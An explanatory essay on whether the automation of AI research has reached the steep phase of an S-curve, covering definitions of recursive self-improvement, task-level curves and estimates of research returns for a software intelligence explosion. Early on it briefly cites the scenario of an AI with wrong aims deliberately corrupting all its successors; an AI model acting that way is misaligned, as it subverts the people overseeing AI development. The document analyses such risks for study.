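# Recursive self-improvement and the S-curve: is the automation of AI research in its steep phase?

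## What recursive self-improvement is, and what would count as its steep phase

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Companies that build large AI models now use them to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, and the results go into the next model. If that model is also better at this work, the one after it may arrive sooner or improve by more. Progress could then speed up until research runs short of something it needs, such as new ideas, computing power or data. Plotted against time, AI ability would rise slowly, then steeply, then level off, forming an S-curve.

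People disagree about whether AI research had reached the steep part of the S-curve by late 2026. Some of the disagreement is about what AI systems can do and how much they help with research, but much of it comes from people using "recursive self-improvement" and "S-curve" to mean different things.

### Why the speed matters

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish a self-accelerating process from ordinary AI progress by its speed. Sudden increases in ability leave less time to build technical and social safeguards, and regulators, legislatures and courts may lag behind. A firm or state with a small technical lead could gain a very large advantage in power, and political elites might gain a temporary surge of influence and use it to capture institutions. Workers' costs of changing jobs may also rise with the pace of change.

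Some further dangers are specific to AI that builds AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, points out that a single AI with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all of its successors. Bigger jumps between releases would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. These arguments describe mechanisms, and nobody has measured how large the effects would be. Neither danger depends on runaway growth. A constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

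Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to worries of this kind in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The post, as quoted in Scientific American, said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that institutions and safety research could keep up.

### From Good's machine to the definitions of 2026

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep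 it under control (quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

The word "unquestionably" is doubtful, because the argument is a reason to expect a series of ever better machines but doesn't establish how much better each one would be. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the series could continue forever without the total gain exceeding twice the first improvement. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, noting that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input stays scarce. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, records that the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis and stated it in a form that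 measurements could count against: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it. The idea then was a "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took an approach closer to that of economists and asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power results from using thinking power to make better minds.

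What happens inside AI companies resembles the seed AI only loosely. A model helps employees, alongside many copies of itself, to build a different model. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks with some justice what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Usage has spread accordingly. A note from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorts the current meanings by how strong the feedback has to be:

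- Any feedback from a model's ability to the improvement of models is enough. The note places the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk here.
- The feedback must be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage gain per year itself goes up. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term this way.
- AI must do the whole job. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

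Recursive self-improvement has been under way for a long time if the term is read loosely, since nearly every technology that helps to make its own tools would qualify. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "We are not there yet" in the strictest sense. Clark has used both senses, and Cunningham quotes the labels: a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore not very informative unless the speaker specifies the sense.

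Full automation is also neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. Human researchers could speed up from year to year if their tools kept improving, and a laboratory without them could still slow down if each discovery took more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the disputed term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed.

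### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Work on the next one starts with ideas for changes, such as a different network design, a cleaner selection of training text, or a new way to train the model on problems with checkable answers. Researchers test these ideas in smaller or shorter training runs, and the computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. The changes that work go into the final training run, which uses training compute and a large body of data. Running the finished model takes inference compute. Most of this serves customers, but a growing part is used for research, where the model writes code and runs experiments. Labour here means the people who choose, build and interpret the experiments.

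AI research mostly produces algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little training compute a given level of ability requires. If a new method reaches last year's ability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so a laboratory that triples its efficiency and quadruples its training compute has twelve times as much effective compute. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay on the automation of AI research, describes the daily work as a grinding pursuit of small gains in architecture, datasets and software tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says these gains together increase algorithmic efficiency about fourfold each year.

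Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates for each of these quantities:

| Quantity | Estimated growth or size |
|---|---|
| Labour | Total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text; 3.5- to tenfold a year for the whole process |
| Training compute | Four- to fivefold a year since 2010 |
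| Experiment compute | About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 |
| Inference compute for research | At OpenAI, internal coding took a share of research compute that grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| Data | Almost no public estimates of spending |

The figures vary in quality. Laboratories have published little about training compute since 2024, which also makes recent efficiency growth hard to estimate, and total staff counts are a poor guide to the number of researchers. Still, the figures show that nearly every input was growing several-fold a year as AI systems began to help with research, so fast progress alone is weak evidence of feedback.

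Economists measure each input's contribution by its elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a one per cent change in that input, with the other inputs fixed. If one per cent more researchers, using the same computers, find half a per cent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. At that elasticity, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the number of improvements by the square root of two, or about 1.4.

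### Three curves with one name

People who place AI research on "the S-curve" may have any of three graphs in mind.

The *automation curve* shows how the share of research tasks done by AI changes over time. It has to flatten at the top because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. A company that announces that AI writes most of its code is reporting a point on this kind of curve.

The *feedback curve* plots the improvement that research with the current model adds to the next one against the current model's ability, rather than time, with human labour and computing power held constant. One would expect the curve to be nearly flat while models are too weak to help, to steepen as they become useful, and to flatten again when something else limits research. If both axes are logarithmic, the slope is an elasticity, and the steep phase is where the slope exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues base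 their condition for self-sustaining acceleration on the same threshold.

The *ability curve* plots what the best models can do against time. This graph matters most for safety and the economy, and it most resembles the popular image of take-off.

A numerical example shows why the threshold is one. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes a system with 200 units of input that produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once the inputs have doubled to 400, the system needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%. An output of 80 would raise the growth rate to 2%, and at 800 units of input, an output of 320 would raise it to 4%. If output less than doubles each time input doubles, the growth rate falls, although the absolute gains still get larger.

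The automation curve can be steep while the feedback curve has a slope below one. Suppose a laboratory's model scores 100 on some scale of ability, and the laboratory's research adds 40 points in a year, a gain of 40%. The next model it puts to work scores 200, and the share of research work that AI can do rises from 20% to 60%. If automated work takes no time, a project that used to take people 80 hours now takes them 40, so they finish projects twice as fast. Suppose the easiest improvements are also gone, so that each project yields a quarter less. Research then adds 60 points a year instead of 40. Ability has doubled but the yield is only 1.5 times as large, which is a slope of about 0.6. The yearly gain has fallen from 40% to 30%, even though the automated share of the work has tripled.

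Real laboratories could do better or worse than this one, and serious opinions vary widely. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expected each frontier laboratory's effective workforce, counting AI researchers, to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. It considered three scenarios for the yearly gain in efficiency: a tenfold increase (which it thought unlikely), a doubling, and a rise of only a fifth. The outcome depends on how many improvements human researchers have missed, and on whether computing limits or management decisions delay the tests. The automation curve is much the same in all three scenarios.

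The ability curve can mislead in the opposite direction. It bends upwards if companies buy chips faster or hire more people, whatever the slope of the feedback curve. Salvaggio reports METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models gained in a year what had previously taken two. Even with a well-measured acceleration like this one, researchers still need to separate out AI's own contribution and ask whether the acceleration would continue with the other inputs fixed.

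Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it, so any claim about acceleration has to specify the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard score for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that general measures of AI ability have the same problem, since progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

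### Why acceleration is only one part of the curve

Forethought describes accelerating growth as "always just one part of an s-curve". Human population is an example of the accelerating part. By Forethought's rounded figures, it doubled between 1760 and 1900, then again in 60 years, then again in 40. No process can keep accelerating like this, because in a finite world doubling the inputs eventually yields less than double the output.

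The textbook S-curve is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the level reached, dA/dt its rate of change, k the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. While A is small, the subtracted term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. A rises fastest in absolute terms at half the ceiling and stops growing at K. But its percentage growth rate, k(1 − A/K), falls from the very beginning. A logistic curve therefore looks steep in the middle but never has a steep phase in the sense used for the feedback curve. A curve has such a phase only if the first term grows faster than in proportion to A, at least for a while, before the subtracted term overtakes it.

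Several things could be the subtracted term. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible form, and existing data lack information about many domains. Some components have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if the low-level routines that run on chips are already 50% efficient, they can improve by at most a factor of two. When AI speeds up only such parts of research, progress accelerates temporarily. This growth spurt ends when the parts AI cannot improve become the limit.

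Progress is also limited by the time each turn of the loop takes, from one model to the successor it helps to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, a new pretraining method months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines decades. The paper sketches a plausible sequence in which ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens each turn of the loop, and settles into a faster exponential when the turns can get no shorter. Finally, ability levels off as it nears a ceiling. In this account, acceleration ends well before progress does, and the fastest sustained progress comes after the acceleration. The ceiling might be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, in which case even a short period of acceleration could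 cover a very large range of ability.

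## Sorting AI research into tasks, each with its own S-curve

The feedback curve treats AI research as a single activity, although models became useful for some parts of it years before others. *The low-hanging fruit of AI self-improvement*, a March 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, splits the curve into ten, one for each kind of work that goes into a new model. Each curve's horizontal axis is how good AI is at that work, and its vertical axis is how much AI's help with it improves the next model.

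The curve for data cleaning starts out flat, because a weak model misjudges too many documents to be useful. It steepens as the model's judgements become reliable, and flattens again once most of the bad documents are gone. AI would pass through the steep phase of the overall curve in fewer generations than the width of that phase on the graph suggests, because each generation is a bigger step than the last.

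The author also proposes a way to predict a jump. A new model benefits only from the AI that was available while people were building it, so the abilities that today's models have and their predecessors lacked have not yet had their full effect on a released model. If AI has only just become useful for many kinds of work, models should improve quickly over the next release or two.

### Why it matters when each curve rises

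A made-up example shows how the separate curves combine. Suppose AI research consists of three kinds of work, and the improvement from each follows a logistic curve of height 1 and width 0.5:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/0.5))

Here x is the ability of AI and m is the midpoint, where the curve is at half its height and rises fastest. Its slope there is the height divided by four times the width, which is 0.5, so no single kind of work can reach the threshold of one.

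The three curves can have a combined slope above one if they rise at nearly the same time. With midpoints at 1, 1.5 and 2, the middle curve has a slope of 0.5 at x = 1.5 and the other two have slopes of 0.39 each, so the combined slope is about 1.29. It stays above one from about x = 0.86 to x = 2.14. If the midpoints are 1, 4 and 7, each curve has almost levelled off before the next starts to climb, and the combined slope never exceeds about 0.51. The total improvement is three units in both cases, so whether there is a steep phase depends on whether many tasks become automatable at once.

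The post comes with a web tool, the *Recursive Self-Improvement S-Curve Estimator*, in which readers drag dots along the curves and choose a weight for each category. The tool takes a weighted average of the curves instead of adding them, and an average is never steeper than its steepest component. With equal weights, the maximum slopes in the example would be 0.43 and 0.17. The tool can therefore show when AI's help is growing fastest, but not whether the slope has passed one.

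### Software work

The author marked each curve with guessed positions for the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The reasons for the guesses matter more than the exact positions.

In March 2026, bug fixing was in the steep part of its S-curve. Training often succeeds despite software errors, so they can go unnoticed while wasting computing power, and AI had only recently become good at finding them. Supporting tools, which display what is happening in a training run or show where the data are weak, were in a similar position. In 2019 the author trained a model to judge whether apples were ripe, and built a tool that collected its worst mistakes. This made patterns easy to spot, such as failures when strong light washed out the middle of the fruit. The author thought that AI could already build such tools much faster, and that they would be trivial for the next generation. The curve for tools should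 then begin to flatten, because making them even easier to build would add little.

Bug fixing has since moved further along its S-curve. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Those errors had no obvious connection to training, but Anthropic also reported a case that did. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. Agents did worse on harder engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving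 inference, the running of finished models.

Automating experiments would be more valuable. Here a researcher supplies the idea, and AI writes and runs a small-scale test of it. This category was also in its steep phase in March, and still well below its ceiling. That month OpenAI judged that its GPT-5.4 model fell short of a capable mid-career research engineer. By September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were also running more experiments. Yet in November figures reported by Udinmwen, agents completed only 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. An agent that sometimes finishes several days' work can evidently still fail at much shorter tasks, so this curve probably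 had a good deal further to rise.

The fourth software category is closed-loop optimisation, in which AI changes a program, a computer scores the result, and the cycle repeats. Typical targets are low-level chip routines and training settings. This work was the furthest along, because quick and reliable scores make up for a lack of deep understanding. Examples include Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent that had just cut a small model's training time by about 11%.

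Anthropic gives each new Claude model a test of this kind, asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model without failing any correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also lists optimisation among the areas where agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks. AI has clearly become much better at this work, but it is harder to judge how much the next model will benefit, because engineers have already tuned the code for large training runs and a small test program may leave far more room for improvement. The curve for optimisation could be the first to flatten, even as the test scores keep rising.

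### Data

Much of the text used for training is poor, and there is far too much of it for people to read, so companies mostly filter it with crude programs. Even a small model can score each document for quality, so that the worst can be discarded, and for difficulty, so that training can move from easy material to hard. Because this work is simple but too large to do by hand, data cleaning is a natural candidate for the steep part of the S-curve. Automating it would be especially valuable if, as the author suspects, much of the progress credited to algorithms really comes from better data. There are few public estimates of spending on data, so outsiders can't tell how far data cleaning has moved along its curve since March.

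Synthetic data are training examples that AI produces. They are useful because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A laboratory can have its current model attempt a problem many times, keep only the best attempts and train the next model on those, which raises the average quality of the next model's answers. This was already common in mathematics, programming and games. The method was at an earlier point on its S-curve for art and writing, because people disagree about how to score the results.

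The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found a similar divide in the abilities of finished models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The pattern fits the post's account, but synthetic data isn't the only possible explanation, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, depends on the same kind of checking. The pattern also doesn't show whether synthetic data can make up for a shortage of human text.

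### Hardware

In March, chip design was still early on its S-curve. Google already used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the components on its AI chips, but the author knew of little use of AI in the many other design stages. Some of those stages require detailed knowledge of how a factory will make the chip or what calculations the chip will run. The author was "very unsure" about data centre layout, which involves networks, power, cooling and job scheduling.

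A category can stay in the early part of its S-curve for a long time despite successes. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), a catalogue from the Center for AI Safety, already included AI-designed circuits in graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. The progress Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 was in software and research, so it gives no reason to move either hardware category further along its curve.

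### Ideas

The last two categories concern what to try, and finding existing ideas is the easier of the two. No researcher has read every relevant paper or every record of a laboratory's old experiments, and a model can search both. Models had also become much better at working with published research. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. This supports placing the search for existing ideas in the steep part of its S-curve.

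Of the ten tasks, original research was the earliest on its S-curve. The author counts only ideas that are new and expensive to test, which separates this task from optimisation. In March, AI had worse research taste than people, meaning it was worse at judging which ideas deserved a test. Laboratories also had more ideas than they had computing power to test, so extra mediocre ideas were of little use. The author expects the curve to stay low until AI's taste surpasses that of the best researchers, and then perhaps to rise steeply, because better choices would make every experiment more valuable.

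Later evidence shows some improvement in choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive path, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session turned out compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. The rise between the two models is more informative than either score. Anthropic chose these moments because the human decision had gone badly, so the scores don't show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers.

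METR set AI models the harder task of designing new tests of AI ability. In November 2026, its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. AI had begun to improve at original research, but was probably still on the flat part of that curve.

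### The forecast and its weak points

The exercise left the author more confident of rapid gains in the near term, with "no strong opinions" about what would follow. The author reasoned that people had built the models of early 2026 mostly without this kind of AI help, that the models then in training would get some of it, and that AI would do most of the work of training the next generation. The forecast of rapid gains has held up so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has been twice as fast since October 2025. But part of that period came before the post, and faster progress overall doesn't confirm where any one category is on its S-curve.

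The author admits most of the method's weaknesses. The placements are one person's guesses, and the axes have no scale, so the curves can't establish a slope above one. The list mostly contains work that people or AI already do, and probably omits kinds of work that will matter later. It also leaves out limits on hardware supply. The author accepts that progress could slow once the easy improvements to algorithms are gone.

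The overlap between categories is a bigger problem than the author suggests. Bug fixing, tool building and automated experiments all draw on the ability to write software, so one advance in coding moves three dots at once. This looks like three separate tasks becoming automatable together, which is the pattern that is supposed to signal a steep phase. A company's figure for the share of its code that AI writes mixes these categories in the same way.

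Adding the curves together also assumes that a gain in one kind of work counts in full even if the others don't improve. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In the 718 firms it covers, which adopted AI coding tools at different times, programmers became more productive, but the gain did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Most software firms don't train frontier models, but AI laboratories also have to check work before they can use it.

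In the extreme case, research moves only as fast as its slowest part. The improvement in the three-curve example is then three times the height of the lowest curve, instead of the sum of all three. The combined slope still reaches 1.5, but only when AI reaches the last midpoint, which is at x = 2 if the midpoints are close together and x = 7 if they are far apart. Until then, gains in the other two kinds of work make no difference. Real research probably falls between this case and simple addition. The closer it is to the extreme case, the more the timing of a steep phase depends on the work that AI does worst, such as original research, and the less on how many other curves are already rising.

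## Whether doubling research effort more than doubles software progress

If AI could do every research task well, no single task would hold the others back. The pace of progress would then depend on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson consider a laboratory where AI does all the software research and the number of chips never grows. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from computing power, such as algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.

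Eth and Davidson put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration in this situation at 30% to 60% if nobody steps in to slow it down. The estimate depends mainly on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### The loop in rounds

Each round of the loop starts when AI researchers find a software improvement. The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which look for the next improvement.

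In the report's simplest example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in six weeks and progress has sped up. If it takes six papers, they need three months and progress has slowed down. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles every time.

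The same condition can be written in terms of r. Suppose the software level S is proportional to E^r, where E is all the research effort so far. Doubling S then requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), and the work needed for each new doubling grows by that factor too. Since the workforce has doubled in the meantime, the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last when r is greater than one. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work as the last and takes 35% longer. If r is 1.3, it needs 1.70 times as much work and takes 15% less time. The table assumes, as Eth and Davidson do for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

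| Doubling | Software level afterwards | Days needed if r = 0.7 | Days needed if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 41 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 | 55 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 74 | 19 |
| 5 | 32 | 100 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 134 | 14 |

Six doublings take about four months if r is 1.3 and about 14 months if r is 0.7. With r at 1.3, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the formula gives infinitely good software after about 206 days. In reality, r would fall as software approached some limit. With r at 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still improves 32-fold in about ten months. Eth and Davidson think this might be comparable to a year of progress in 2025 from software and hardware combined. The improvement would also start from systems that can already do all AI research.

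The feedback curve has the same threshold. In this model its slope is 2 − 1/r, which is about 0.57 when r is 0.7 and 1.23 when r is 1.3.

The table exaggerates the difference between the two cases, because it assumes that ten AIs achieve as much in one month as one AI does in ten. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some work and compete for the compute to run experiments. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent by a number p, which they put at about 0.3. Each doubling then takes 9% longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 5% less time if r is 1.3. The threshold is still r = 1, but progress slows down below it and speeds up above it much more gradually.

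### Where the estimates of r come from

People did nearly all past AI research, so one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate from image recognition most relevant. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth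 and Davidson also roughly estimated r at 4 for algorithms in general by comparing efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

These figures leave out new abilities and many improvements made after the main training run. With an allowance for both, Eth and Davidson's best guess was 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers benefited from growing computing power.

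Davidson and Houlden's central value is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the image recognition figure and adjusted it in steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
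| Researchers can't look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Earlier research has used up some of the improvements | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the first adjustment. Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many doublings of the AI workforce would be as useful as the smarter, cheaper model made possible by doubling training efficiency. Small machine learning experiments suggested 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and they chose 2. Using 1.7 would have made the final r about 1.0, which is the threshold, and using 2.5 would have made it 1.5. Without this adjustment, r would have been only 0.6. As a check, they estimated r from lower running costs alone and got 1 to 2, but that calculation leaves out the reductions for fixed computing power.

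Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate also rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, and counting a laboratory's staff misses the academic research it draws on. Efficiency is also hard to measure, and estimates often rely on its average growth over many years, which shows little about how returns change. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now do more to settle the question than further analysis of the same data.

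The early estimates also lacked a proper figure for language models, the kind of AI now doing the research. According to a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Ho and Whitfill have since estimated r at 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Their estimate for computer vision is 1.26. The language model figure favors acceleration, but it too comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly.

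Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli gives most weight to the compute needed to run models, because that determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. This adds a second condition for self-sustaining acceleration: the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. Otherwise, more and more AI researchers would be waiting for the same few humans. From the growth of METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimated that this share was probably shrinking fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli doesn't regard this as the probability of an explosion,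 because the data are too poor and the model leaves out experiment compute. Better measurements of the speed of efficiency gains would help most, since it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

### What happens to r when computing power stops growing

The main criticism of these estimates is that they may attribute to research effort gains that came from more computing power. Suppose efficiency doubles 1.4 times while research effort doubles once and experiment compute doubles twice. Dividing the doublings of efficiency by the doublings of effort gives an r of 1.4. But if a doubling of compute contributes as much as a doubling of effort, the gain took three doublings of inputs, and effort alone would have produced less than half a doubling. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would then be well below the threshold.

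Davidson and Houlden give labour and experiment compute equal weight in their equations, but they reduced r by only a quarter on this account, from 4 to 3. They reason that the most valuable experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run. These runs grew with the supply of chips, so laboratories could not run many more experiments of this size. If only such experiments matter, the extra chips did little to raise the past estimates of r, and r needs no correction.

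If small experiments matter too, Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. If an algorithm made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and concentrate on methods such as prompting that need little computing power.

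These replies are weakest if useful experiments have to get larger as models improve. Researchers could then run many low-compute experiments on old models but would learn little from them. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this possibility and call the whole objection an open question. The answer also depends on how far extra labour can substitute for experiment compute.

Growing computing power may also have helped by opening up new improvements. Some algorithms are only useful above a certain scale, so researchers may have found easy gains each time they got more hardware. Davidson and Houlden made their largest reduction, from 3 to 1.7, to account for this effect. They based it on an OpenAI study of image recognition that tracked the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of ability. Efficiency took 16 months to double in that study, compared with nine in Epoch AI's analysis.

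The reduction may not be large enough for language models. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. That is about 9% a year, which would imply an r of only 0.1 using Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. This is probably too pessimistic for a modern laboratory, which already has enough chips to benefit from methods that work best at large scale. But it suggests that much of the past growth in efficiency came from using good ideas on ever larger computers, and this source of growth would disappear if computing power stayed fixed.

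Holding computing power fixed is also a deliberately strict test, since companies would probably keep buying chips and AI could help design and make better ones. Forethought gives the software loop alone about a 50% chance of accelerating, which rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology and 90% if robots can build the chips.

### Time to train each new model

Even with r above one, the loop could be slow if every improvement required a new pretraining run, which can take several months for a leading model. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay acceleration rather than prevent it, partly because fine-tuning, prompting and better tools can improve an existing model.

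A laboratory could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a run takes two months and efficiency improves 30-fold, the laboratory could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. If each run takes k times as long as the previous one, where k is less than 1, the total time for any number of runs can't exceed the length of the first run divided by 1 − k. With a first run of two months, the limit is 20 months if k is 0.9 and eight months if k is 0.75.

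Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make models more capable, so progress accelerates less than it would if training were instant. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it might not be possible to keep shortening the runs while r stays above one. In a separate toy model, Davidson estimated that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

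Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical accelerating case, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles, and retraining raises this to six. This change to the model shifted their forecasts by no more than two percentage points. The effect is small partly because this version assumes that laboratories can always use efficiency gains to shorten training. The delay would be longer if some training steps had a minimum duration.

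### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden also simulated how large and how fast the acceleration would be, starting when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, because of duplicated work and limited compute for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15, but Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious.

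The simulation then proceeds one doubling at a time. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, so r reaches zero when software can improve no further. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the ceiling at random from their ranges. They measured the results in years of total AI progress at 2020 to 2024 rates, and assumed software had supplied half of that progress. Three years of total progress is therefore equivalent to six years of progress from software alone.

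Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and a 40% chance that it would fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% for one year and 10% for four months. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress would equal a thousandfold increase. They think AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, but not 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

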